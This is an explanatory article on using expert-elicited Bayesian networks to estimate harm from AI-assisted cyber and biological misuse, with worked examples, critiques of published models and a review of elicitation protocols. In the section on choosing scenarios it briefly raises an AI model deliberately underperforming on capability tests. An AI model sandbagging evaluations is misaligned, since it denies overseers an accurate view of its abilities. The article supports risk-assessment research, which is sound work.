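# Bayesian networks built from expert judgement as models of AI misuse risk

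## What a Bayesian network is, and why it was proposed for AI misuse

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised the method in the 1980s, and analysts have since used it in medical diagnosis, fault detection and insurance. Since 2025, several research groups have proposed using these networks to estimate how much harm people could do with an AI system's help, mainly through cyber-attacks and biological weapons. There is little data on AI-assisted attacks, so experts supply most of the probabilities.

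### From a test score to an amount of harm

AI developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, most often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Many developers have also published safety frameworks that set a level of ability at which extra safeguards begin. The tests were informative enough while models did badly, because a model that fails easy tasks probably cannot help an attacker much. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), multiple developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some report the same for cyber operations.

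Knowing that a high risk is possible is not the same as knowing how much harm to expect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not outputs. A score contains no information about who would use the AI model, against which target, or how the harm would occur. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, makes the same distinction between a capability, which is a source of risk, and the risk itself, which also depends on attackers and the defences they meet. An earlier white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), examined the thresholds that companies had published for cyber-attacks. It found yes-or-no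 cut-offs, undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and almost no probabilities.

To get from ability to harm, an analyst starts with a misuse pathway: the sequence of events by which a person using an AI system could cause harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, then calculate the expected harm of each pathway as a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

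Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, weighted by their probabilities, in units such as dollars or deaths a year. The analyst calculates it twice for each pathway, once for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help (the baseline) and once for a world with the AI system in it. The difference is the uplift, and the total uplift is the sum across all pathways.

Bicycle theft can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose thieves in a town make 200 attempts a year, succeed one time in ten, and cost the owner 500 dollars per theft. The baseline expected harm is 10,000 dollars a year. If a new cutting tool raises attempts to 300 and doubles the success rate to one in five, expected harm rises to 30,000 dollars, an uplift of 20,000. The extra attempts alone would have added 5,000 dollars and the higher success rate alone 10,000, and the remaining 5,000 comes from the two combined.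 *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) further splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI might draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster.

The baseline is harder to define than the bicycle example suggests. Most company frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with a world without AI, according to the Berkeley paper by Jackson and colleagues, so each small increase in risk can look acceptable while the total keeps growing. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues adds that data on unassisted attacks will become scarce as attackers work AI into their ordinary routines.

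An average can also hide important differences between risks. Ten expected deaths a year could mean ten deaths every year, or one event in a thousand years that kills ten thousand people. It therefore helps to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes, and Murray and colleagues aim for statements of the form "an X per cent probability of more than Y dollars in annual damage". They concede that their method probably understates the total where rare, enormous losses dominate, and they would model those losses separately.

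### The definition

The probability of success is usually the hardest of the three factors in the product to estimate. Success tends to take several steps, which depend on one another and on things like the attacker's skill. A Bayesian network represents these dependencies.

It has three parts: a set of variables, a set of arrows between them, and a probability distribution for each variable. Each variable is a node. An arrow runs from a parent to its child, and no path along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. In the simplest case every node has a short list of possible states, such as true and false. A node with parents has a conditional probability table, which lists the child's probabilities for every combination of the parents' states. A node without parents, a root, needs only one set of probabilities. From these tables anyone can work out the joint probability, meaning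 the probability that all the variables take some particular combination of states:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given".

By the ordinary rules of probability, a joint probability always equals a product in which each variable is conditional on *all* the variables before it. The network's formula conditions each variable only on its parents. As *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (2013) explains, this is valid exactly when each variable is independent of everything except its own descendants once the states of its parents are known. An analyst who leaves out the arrow between two steps of an attack is therefore assuming that, given their parents, success at one does not change the probability of success at the other.

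A Bayesian network can need far fewer numbers than a single table for the joint distribution, which grows exponentially with the number of variables (*Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, 2010). For ten true-or-false variables, the single table needs 1,023 separate numbers, while a network in which no node has more than three parents needs at most 80. This saves a lot of time when an expert has to estimate each number, although the table for any one node still doubles in size with every two-state parent.

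Analysts of misuse nearly always draw an arrow in a Bayesian network to mean that one thing causes another, because they want to know what a safeguard would change. The definition doesn't require this, so it is an assumption in addition to the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues count it among the method's weaknesses, because the causal structure is a strong assumption that can be difficult to validate in full.

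### A train strike and two commuters

*Definition of BBNs*, a teaching page hosted at Queen Mary University of London, uses a network with three nodes. A train strike is the parent, and its two children are "Norman is late" and "Martin is late". Let the probability of a strike on a given day be 0.1, and let the two conditional tables be these:

| | Strike | No strike |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Norman is late | 0.8 | 0.1 |
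| Probability that Martin is late | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Norman is punctual unless the trains stop. Martin is often late whatever happens.

Reasoning forwards, from cause to effect, means averaging over the states of the parent. The probability that Norman is late is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. For Martin it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.51. The joint formula gives the probability of any complete combination of states. For example, the probability of a strike with both men late is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048.

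Now suppose that Norman turns up late and nobody has heard the news. Bayes' rule runs the calculation backwards, from effect to cause:

P(strike | Norman late) = P(Norman late | strike) × P(strike) ÷ P(Norman late) = 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.47

The probability of a strike has risen from 0.1 to 0.47. If Martin had been late instead, the same rule would give 0.6 × 0.1 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.12, hardly a change. Evidence changes the probability of a parent's state substantially only if it is much more likely under one state than under the other.

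Learning that Norman is late also changes the probability that Martin is late, though no arrow joins them. It raises the probability of a strike to 0.47, which raises the probability that Martin is late from 0.51 to about 0.55. But once somebody confirms the strike, the probability that Martin is late is 0.6 whether Norman is late or not, because the network assumes that the two are independent given the strike.

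### Networks, chains and simulations

Writers on AI risk often mention Bayesian networks in the same breath as two other calculations, and it is worth keeping them apart.

A chain of probabilities multiplies the chances of success of each step in a pathway, in order. Anterola and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success this way. As they correctly say, the product is exact, with no assumption of independence, if each factor is the probability of a step *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. Errors arise when someone uses a step's overall probability instead. If Martin has the same table as Norman, each is late with probability 0.17, and multiplying 0.17 by 0.17 gives 0.029 for both being late. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.073, two and a half times as large, because a strike makes both men more likely to be late. To get the chain right, an expert would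 have to set the second factor at 0.43, allowing for all that the first man's lateness implies about the trains.

In a misuse pathway, the attacker's skill or the AI model's general ability would be the counterpart of the strike. Jackson and colleagues observe in their workshop paper that a model with valuable abilities for one step of an attack probably has them for other steps too, yet most current risk models assume independent parameters. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages. In a network, the analyst can add the shared cause as a parent of several steps, which a bare chain does not allow. A bare chain also covers only the case in which every step succeeds, so it is of little use for reasoning backwards from a partial observation.

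Monte Carlo simulation is a method for estimating how uncertainty about a model's inputs affects its result, and it can be applied to a network, a chain or the three-factor product for expected harm. A computer randomly draws a value for each uncertain input from a range or distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the output is. For example, if the probability of a strike could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, the probability that Norman is late is between 0.135 and 0.24.

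Monte Carlo simulation can be used with a Bayesian network, so the Berkeley paper by Jackson and colleagues seems mistaken to present it as an alternative. The paper also says that simulation typically requires historical data, but Murray and colleagues, who work mostly at the research organisation SaferAI, use experts' estimates. They fit distributions to the estimates, repeatedly sample a value for every parameter, and evaluate a Bayesian network with each set of values. Their companion study of cyber-attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also samples from a network. The spread in their results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the parameters, but not chance variation in the outcomes of individual attacks.

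Murray and colleagues' network is also simpler than a Bayesian network can be. For instance, it has no link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they acknowledge that easier attacks should attract more people. A published model can be called a "Bayesian network" and still be quite close to a chain, so readers have to check which arrows it contains.

### What advocates expect

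Part of the appeal is that the nuclear and aviation industries already use probabilities to assess safety. Nuclear safety analysis relied on showing that a reactor could survive a fixed list of accidents until the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probabilities of whole sequences of failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration now requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. According to Touzet and colleagues, both industries also keep pass-or-fail rules.

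Advocates of using Bayesian networks to model AI misuse make several claims, which so far are mostly about what the method should do. One is that it makes assumptions visible. Touzet and colleagues call a network's assumptions "transparent and auditable", and the Berkeley researchers expect readers to be able to trace an estimate back to its causes. Readers can do this for the arrows in the diagram, but they may not notice missing ones, and they can't see the reasons for a probability of 0.3 in a table unless the analyst has recorded them.

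Murray and colleagues expect numerical estimates to show where experts disagree. Two experts who argue over whether AI makes an attack "significantly" easier may turn out to agree on every step but one, and the analyst can then look for evidence about that step. But they also warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different mechanism, and their combined answers may describe an attack that could not happen. In that case the experts disagree about the scenario, and comparing their numbers will not reveal this.

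The Berkeley paper also proposes that the networks take in benchmark results, tests by hired attackers and incident reports as they arrive, and revise every probability accordingly. In the commuter example, Norman's lateness was useful evidence only because the table gave its probability both with a strike and without one. Similarly, someone has to estimate how probable a benchmark score would be if the model could substantially help attackers and if it could not. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, evaluation results do not map cleanly onto the parameters of risk models.

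Advocates also rely on sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the output changes when inputs or structure change. Murray and colleagues would use it to decide which uncertain number most needs further research. The analysis covers only the model as drawn, so it will miss any variable that nobody thought to include. The workshop paper warns that the conclusions may also shift so much across plausible inputs that no single estimate deserves confidence.

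The Berkeley paper's boldest claim is that Bayesian networks can produce meaningful results where data are scarce. A network will compute a result from any numbers between 0 and 1, so whether that result is meaningful depends on the experts who supply them. Murray and colleagues suggest one external check, which is to review the model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but the yearly figures stay flat. That could work for common kinds of cybercrime, provided the damage is measured consistently from year to year. For catastrophic attacks there are no outcomes to compare with, and Jackson and colleagues note that waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the model. Touzet and colleagues also caution that people tend to trust numbers too much, especially precise-looking ones, so readers may give the model's estimates more weight than they deserve.

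## Drawing the network: scenarios, steps and dependence

An analyst has to decide what a Bayesian network will represent before asking anyone for a probability. The most detailed published procedure for AI misuse comes from Murray and colleagues, who designed it for several kinds of risk but have tested it in depth only on cyber-attacks. The analyst chooses a few scenarios, divides each into steps, and decides how the steps combine. Each choice can greatly change the final estimate.

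### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues describe an attack by three features: the actor who carries it out, the target it harms, and the vector, or type of attack. They recommend using existing classifications for each. For actors, the research organisation RAND sorts cyber operations into five levels, from amateur hacking to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For targets, the American and British governments publish lists of critical sectors, such as health care and transport. For vectors, they start from a list that Rodriguez and colleagues compiled in 2025 from real attempts to use AI in cyber-attacks. Five levels, sixteen sectors and seven vectors give 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail.

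The researchers then drop combinations that seem unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour kinds of attack that have been common. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the companion study, they also grouped similar sectors, removed near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. Nine scenarios remained, including two pairs in which the targets differ in size, to test whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended organisations.

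Because the team chose scenarios where they expected uplift, the average across the nine doesn't estimate uplift for cybercrime as a whole. Their preference for common attacks also makes the selection less likely to include new ones, such as attacks where AI agents are the perpetrators. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That argument gets weaker the longer a model stays in use. They also concede that they gave up breadth for depth, so the scenarios don't add up to a total risk. To compare one scenario's risk with a limit on total risk, somebody would have to estimate its share of the total.

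In their Berkeley paper, Jackson and colleagues leave open whether analysts should draw several networks or one very large one. Separate networks are easier to draw, but the same error can affect all of them. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that underestimate an AI model's abilities, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. The risk estimates for every scenario would then be too low. They expect that this possibility would be the most influential parameter in a network that included it.

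### Choosing the steps

Each scenario has four factors (actors, attempts per actor, probability of success and harm), and Murray and colleagues break the probability of success into the most parts. They start from the harmful event, ask what must happen for it to occur, and then ask the same about each answer until they think an expert could estimate every part.

In the cyber study, the steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 broad objectives, called tactics, and many specific methods, called techniques. A tactic becomes a step only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Preparation sometimes gets a probability of 1, because attackers who fail at it never make an attempt and so are already left out of the number of attempts. Avoiding detection sometimes gets a probability of 1 too, because the probabilities of the other steps may already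 include the risk of being caught. Counting the same obstacle twice would make the attack look harder than it is.

Modellers have to judge how finely to divide a scenario into steps. Narrow steps are easier to think about and to match with a benchmark or safeguard. But when experts estimate a broad step, they can draw on how often attackers succeed at it by any method, whereas a list of methods will always miss some. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when there are data on how often attackers succeed at it but not on how they do it. In the cyber study, they often stay at the level of tactics for state-backed attackers, whose methods are mostly unknown. They also don't split steps that nearly always succeed, since the extra detail would hardly change the result.

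### AND, OR and CHOICE

The analyst also has to specify how the parts of a step combine. Murray and colleagues use three rules. Under AND, every part must succeed. Under OR, one success is enough and the attacker can try all the alternatives. Under CHOICE, one success is also enough, but the attacker can try only one alternative. If the parts are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the formulas for the first two are:

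AND: P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For OR, the probability is 1 minus the chance that every alternative fails. For CHOICE, it is the average of the alternatives' probabilities, weighted by how often the attacker picks each one.

Suppose a student wants a textbook. The library has a copy with probability 0.7, and a friend can lend one with probability 0.6. If either copy will do and there is time to try both, the student succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. If there is time to try only one, the probability is 0.7 for a student who always goes to the library and 0.65 for one who tosses a coin. If the student needs both copies, to work with a partner, the probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The same two numbers can therefore give results from 0.42 to 0.88, depending on the rule. CHOICE also requires a judgement about what attackers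 prefer, and AI could change their preferences as well as their chances of success.

The AND formula that Murray and colleagues print for a node's conditional probability table contains a mistake. It multiplies together the probability of each requirement that is present and a factor of 1 for each that is absent, so the chance of success goes up when a requirement is missing. The table should contain 0 whenever any requirement is missing. Their formula for a complete path, the plain product given above, is correct.

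A shared cause affects AND and OR in opposite directions. Suppose half the year is exam season, when the library has a copy with probability 0.5 and the friend with probability 0.3, and both probabilities are 0.9 for the rest of the year. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.6, but the probability of getting both copies is now 0.48 instead of 0.42, and the probability of getting at least one is 0.82 instead of 0.88. An analyst who ignores the exam season will underestimate the probability of an attack that needs several steps to succeed, and overestimate that of an attack that needs only one of several alternatives to succeed.

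The error can be large when two routes share a step. Suppose both copies are in a building that is open half the time, and each is independently available with probability 0.8 when the building is open. Each route then succeeds with probability 0.4, and putting those totals into the OR formula gives 0.64, which is more than the 0.5 chance that the building is open. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps directly instead of combining the totals for whole routes.

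### What two states leave out

Each tactic in the cyber study has two states, success and failure. The team acknowledges that this ignores partial success, such as getting only some of the data. It also ignores steps that improve the attacker's chances without being essential. An attacker may need the same tactic several times, and later uses may be easier because the first one revealed a method that works. The team asks experts for a single probability that covers all the uses, which makes the model simpler but the probability harder to estimate well.

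An analyst could add a third state for partial success, but the network would then need many more probabilities. A two-state node with three two-state parents needs eight. If all four nodes have three states, the child node's table has 27 rows with two free probabilities in each, or 54 in total.

The formula for expected harm uses only the average chance of success per attempt, so it works even if repeated attempts on a target depend on one another. The chance of *at least one* success, however, varies with how the attempts are related. With ten independent attempts that each have a one-in-ten chance, it is 0.65. But if every attempt succeeds against one target in ten and none succeeds against the other nine, ten attempts on a single target have only a 0.1 chance of producing a success, although the average per attempt is the same. Learning has the opposite effect. Touzet and colleagues point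 out that attackers use their failures to design the next attempt, so a model that treats all attempts as identical and independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

### Conditioning on earlier steps

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps gives the exact probability that the attack succeeds when each one is conditional on the success of all the earlier steps (the chain rule). Anterola and colleagues define their probabilities this way. In the cyber study, the experts condition each tactic only on the one before it. The team argues that this gives the same overall probability because the attack fails if any tactic fails. That reason alone isn't enough, as an example with exams shows.

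Suppose half the candidates at a school are well prepared and pass any exam with probability 0.9, while the others pass with probability 0.3. Everyone sits ten exams. The chance of passing any one exam is 0.6. Among candidates who passed the previous exam it is 0.75, because more of them are well prepared, and among those who passed all nine earlier exams it is almost 0.9. Multiplying ten factors of each kind gives very different answers:

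| Condition on each factor | Probability of passing all ten |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006 |
| Passed the previous exam | 0.045 |
| Passed all earlier exams | 0.174 |

Only the last is right. Conditioning on the previous exam is much better than assuming independence, but the result is still about a quarter of the true figure.

The two methods agree in two cases. The first is when success at a step requires success at all the earlier ones. If the school lets candidates sit an exam only after passing all those before it, anyone who passed the fifth has also passed the first four, so conditioning on the fifth pass is the same as conditioning on all five. The second is when a Markov assumption holds, which means that once we know the outcome of the previous step, the earlier outcomes don't change the probability of success at the next one. This assumption fails in the original example, because each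 additional pass is further evidence that a candidate is well prepared.

Cyber-attacks are often more like the school with entry requirements, since an attacker usually can't try a late step without getting through the early ones. An expert who hears "given success at the previous tactic" may well imagine an attack that has got that far. But the cyber study notes that attackers may use tactics in a different order or return to them, so it isn't always clear what "previous" covers. The question should state that all the earlier steps have succeeded. In the prompt that Murray and colleagues publish for AI models standing in for experts, the models estimate the average success rate across attempts that vary in skill and in the target's defences. Their answer would correspond to the 0.6 in the example unless the assumptions supplied for a step restrict the average to attempts that have reached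 it.

Defining a probability correctly doesn't guarantee that the number given for it is correct. Anterola and colleagues neglect the correlation between stages, but their numbers would already include it if they really were conditional on success at all earlier stages. The numbers are their own illustrative assumptions, and may be closer to overall success rates than the definition allows.

Other features of the cyber models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Each scenario specifies the type of attacker and target, so skill and defences vary less than they would across all attacks. The benchmark score is a parent of many steps, which accounts for some of the dependence between them. But organisations of the same type still differ, and a careless one will make several steps easier at once. An analyst can add a shared cause like this as another parent of those steps, or use a copula,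 a function that links the probability distributions of separate variables and sets how strongly the variables move together. Murray and colleagues decided against copulas to keep the models simple. Copulas would also require more estimates.

The shortcut also leaves half of each table empty, because the experts never estimate the chance of success at a tactic given *failure* at the previous one. The cyber study calls the network "somewhat underparameterized" and explains that it can't be used to work out the probability of one tactic from the outcome of another. The network can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but a defender who has seen one step succeed can't use it to infer what else has probably happened.

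### Other diagrams

Safety engineers have long used simpler diagrams. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to its causes through AND and OR rules. For a serious kitchen fire, the tree might require a burning pan AND a failure to put it out, and the failure might come from a broken alarm OR an empty house. Touzet and colleagues note that fault trees help identify the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. An event tree runs forwards from the burning pan, branching according to whether the alarm sounds and whether someone is at home, until each branch ends in an outcome. A bow-tie diagram puts the fire in the middle, with a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right, and marks the safeguards on both sides. An attack tree is much like a fault tree, but the event at the top is an attacker's goal.

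An analyst can turn any fault tree into a Bayesian network by giving each AND or OR its own node, with a table containing only zeros and ones. Murray and colleagues build parts of their networks as trees, but they prefer networks overall because trees are worse at representing feedback, shared causes and uncertainty about the inputs. They are right about shared causes. Uncertain inputs are a weaker reason, since engineers widely use Monte Carlo simulation with fault trees and event trees, as Touzet and colleagues report. Feedback is not a reason to prefer an ordinary Bayesian network, which can't contain loops. Markov models, which describe how a system moves from one state to another over time, can represent feedback, but they need many states and transition rates that nobody has measured. Murray and colleagues consider a model without time adequate for a one-year estimate.

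The cyber study gives three reasons for rejecting attack trees. A tree for one particular computer network wouldn't represent the variety of real targets, little data is available at that level of detail, and experts would have to supply an impractical number of estimates. These are good reasons to use broader steps, but a Bayesian network drawn in the same detail would have the same problems. A Bayesian network can represent shared causes and update on partial evidence better than a tree can, but the cyber models make limited use of both abilities.

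### Does splitting the question improve the answer?

The procedure assumes that people judge parts better than wholes. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. In an early study, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in 1970. They concluded that estimating components and multiplying them usually improved accuracy.

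MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the benefit of splitting a question into parts depends on the question. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and had them estimate ten quantities, directly or in parts. For the six largest quantities, all in the millions or billions, splitting the question reduced the median error from a factor of about 27 to a factor of about 8. The largest improvement was for the number of car accidents a year, where the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to less than 2. But for four small quantities, the median error rose from a factor of about 3 to about 10. The worst case was the number of Argentines who emigrate to the United States each year. People were as uncertain about each part as about the whole, so multiplying the parts added error.

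MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole, and that errors in them shouldn't all go in the same direction. Two overestimates of 20 per cent combine into one of 44 per cent, and ten would make the result about six times too high. Compounding is a serious worry for models of AI misuse, because an expert who overrates AI in general will probably overrate it at every step. But the annual damage from a type of cyber-attack is a large and very uncertain number, so dividing it into attackers, attempts and harm resembles the cases in which splitting helped. The experiment provides less support for dividing a probability of success into ten steps.

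*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) compared direct and decomposed probability estimates for 32 general knowledge questions in two experiments. The decomposed estimates were more accurate, and more consistent when the same business students answered again. SaferAI's researchers have cited this study in support of detailed questions, but it tested a different calculation. The students estimated the probability of an answer under different conditions, and a formula combined the results, much as the probability that Norman is late combines days with and without a strike. This kind of averaging tends to reduce random error and makes extreme answers less extreme. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps makes answers more extreme, because each extra step pushes the result closer to zero. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*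 explains that whether random error shrinks depends on the characteristics of the component estimates.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the typical mistake with long chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) discusses his example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver that gave Donald Trump a 50 per cent chance at each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, or less than 2 per cent overall. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages without imagining that Trump had already passed the earlier ones. One surprising result can't prove a forecast wrong, but the mistake Yudkowsky suspected is the same as using 0.6 for every exam. People may also be reluctant to give probabilities close to 1, which can make the overall probability too low. Ten steps at 0.8 give 0.11, while ten at 0.95 give 0.60. A long list of unlikely routes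 joined by OR can have the opposite effect and make an attack look probable, since ten independent routes at 0.1 each give 0.65.

More recently, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI forecaster that broke questions about future events into sub-questions. This strategy improved the average Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better). However, the forecaster used the answers to the sub-questions as additional information for an overall judgement rather than multiplying them. The strategy also involved more research, which may explain part of the gain.

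Some critics of SaferAI's models would rather tell experts what an AI model can do and ask them to estimate the total annual damage directly. The experts can then allow for effects the network leaves out, such as profitable attacks drawing in more attackers but also leading victims to spend more on defence, and the easiest targets eventually running out. The critics are also unimpressed that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. Experts who agree about every step but not about the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and that disagreement doesn't show in the network because the analyst has chosen the structure for them.

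SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert imagines a different scenario when asked a broad one. A single overall estimate also doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk, which is much of what defenders want to know. The researchers admit they don't know whether the more careful answers make up for the errors introduced by combining them.

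Both sides have a point, and the obvious test is to ask the same experts for both a direct estimate and the network's inputs. If an expert's direct estimate is ten times what the network calculates from that expert's own answers, one of the answers is wrong or the network is missing something the expert considers important. SaferAI's researchers would like to use direct estimates as a check, but so far they have lacked the money and the experts' time.

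## Eliciting the probabilities from experts

After drawing a network, an analyst has to fill in every entry in its tables with a number. Where data are scarce, the numbers come from structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for asking experts for probabilities or quantities, recording their uncertainty and combining their answers. People who know a subject well may still be poor at estimating its probabilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 professional elicitation studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of whether their stated uncertainty fitted the true answers.

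### Four procedures

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares the procedures that health-care researchers use most. In the Delphi method, each expert answers alone, sees a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. The experts have no other contact with each other. The cycle repeats, and the organisers expect the answers to converge. Convergence has no agreed definition, and for single values organisers have accepted anything from 51 to 80 per cent agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by stopping after a fixed number of rounds and combining the experts' answers mathematically.

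SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, begins with a one-to-one session in which a facilitator helps each expert express a probability distribution. The experts then meet, usually in person, to discuss why their answers differ and try to agree on a single distribution. If they can't agree, the facilitator has them consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views.

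Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the IDEA protocol in detail in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The protocol is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first investigate the questions and make private estimates. They then see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically, without requiring the experts to agree. Murray and colleagues use this procedure for AI misuse and also have every expert write down the reasons for each first estimate.

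Roger Cooke's classical model doesn't require experts to discuss the questions with each other. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the expert doesn't know. The experts' scores on the calibration questions determine how much weight their other answers receive.

Soares and colleagues warn that consensus can make the final distribution too narrow by leaving out the experts' disagreement. They still see a use for SHELF when evidence is so scarce that experts need to learn from one another. This is true of AI misuse, but decision-makers there also need to know how much the experts disagree, which favours IDEA or Cooke's model. An analyst can also combine these two methods by using Cooke's weights in IDEA's last step.

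Discussion can change a group's estimate a great deal. In one exercise that Hemming and colleagues describe, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the participants answered 0.5 or less, but the other answer was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

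*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger test on the same reef, in which 76 participants in eight groups predicted 14 measurements, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved both. This is good evidence for the procedure, but it comes from quantities that monitoring programmes regularly measure, and nobody does this for the success of AI-assisted attacks.

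### IDEA's four questions

For each number, Murray and colleagues put four questions to the expert, in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the limits first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Thinking about the extremes also helps them think of reasons the value might be unusually low or high. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages useless ones, such as 0 and 1 for a probability. A confidence below 50 per cent would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, which people rarely believe.

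The analyst then converts every range to the same level of confidence. With lowest value L, highest value U, best guess B, stated confidence C and desired confidence S, Hemming and colleagues calculate:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S ÷ C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S ÷ C

An expert who answers 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 60 per cent therefore has a 90 per cent range from 0.15 to 0.60. Experts choose their own confidence level, even though the analyst will change it, because earlier experiments found that people are less overconfident when they do so, according to Hemming and colleagues.

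For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues leave out the fourth question because few people can say how confident they are in a degree of belief. Murray and colleagues keep it. Keeping it is reasonable if the probability means the share of many attempts that succeed, since that share has a true value and an expert can be more or less sure about it. It is harder to justify for a one-off catastrophe. The experts also need to understand that their range should cover uncertainty about the *average* success rate, not the difference in success rates between easy and hard targets.

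### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Suppose two geographers estimate the lengths of ten rivers without looking them up, and each gives a 90 per cent range for every river. A well-calibrated geographer's ranges should contain about nine of the ten true lengths. An overconfident geographer's ranges are too narrow and might contain only five. Bad luck could explain a few misses, so the analyst calculates how probable such a poor result would be if each range really had a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer:

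| | Well calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges containing the true length | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Probability of a result this poor or poorer | 0.65 | 0.0016 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy × informativeness | 0.65 | 0.0033 |
| Share of the weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Anyone can give a range that contains the true length, such as one metre to a million kilometres, so Cooke's model scores informativeness as well as accuracy. Narrower distributions score higher on informativeness. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight. In the example, the overconfident geographer is twice as informative but still gets almost no weight.

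In the actual accuracy test, experts usually give three percentiles, which are the values that they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. The analyst compares how often the true answers fall in each of the four resulting intervals with the expected 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. The accuracy score largely determines the weights because it varies so much between experts. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies, in which the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off usually receive no weight.

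Experts who know how the scoring works might try to manipulate it. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the weights encourage honest answers to each question. Colson and Cooke reply that honesty gives the best expected score in the long run, but this is only partly reassuring when a panel has just ten calibration questions.

### Equal or unequal weights

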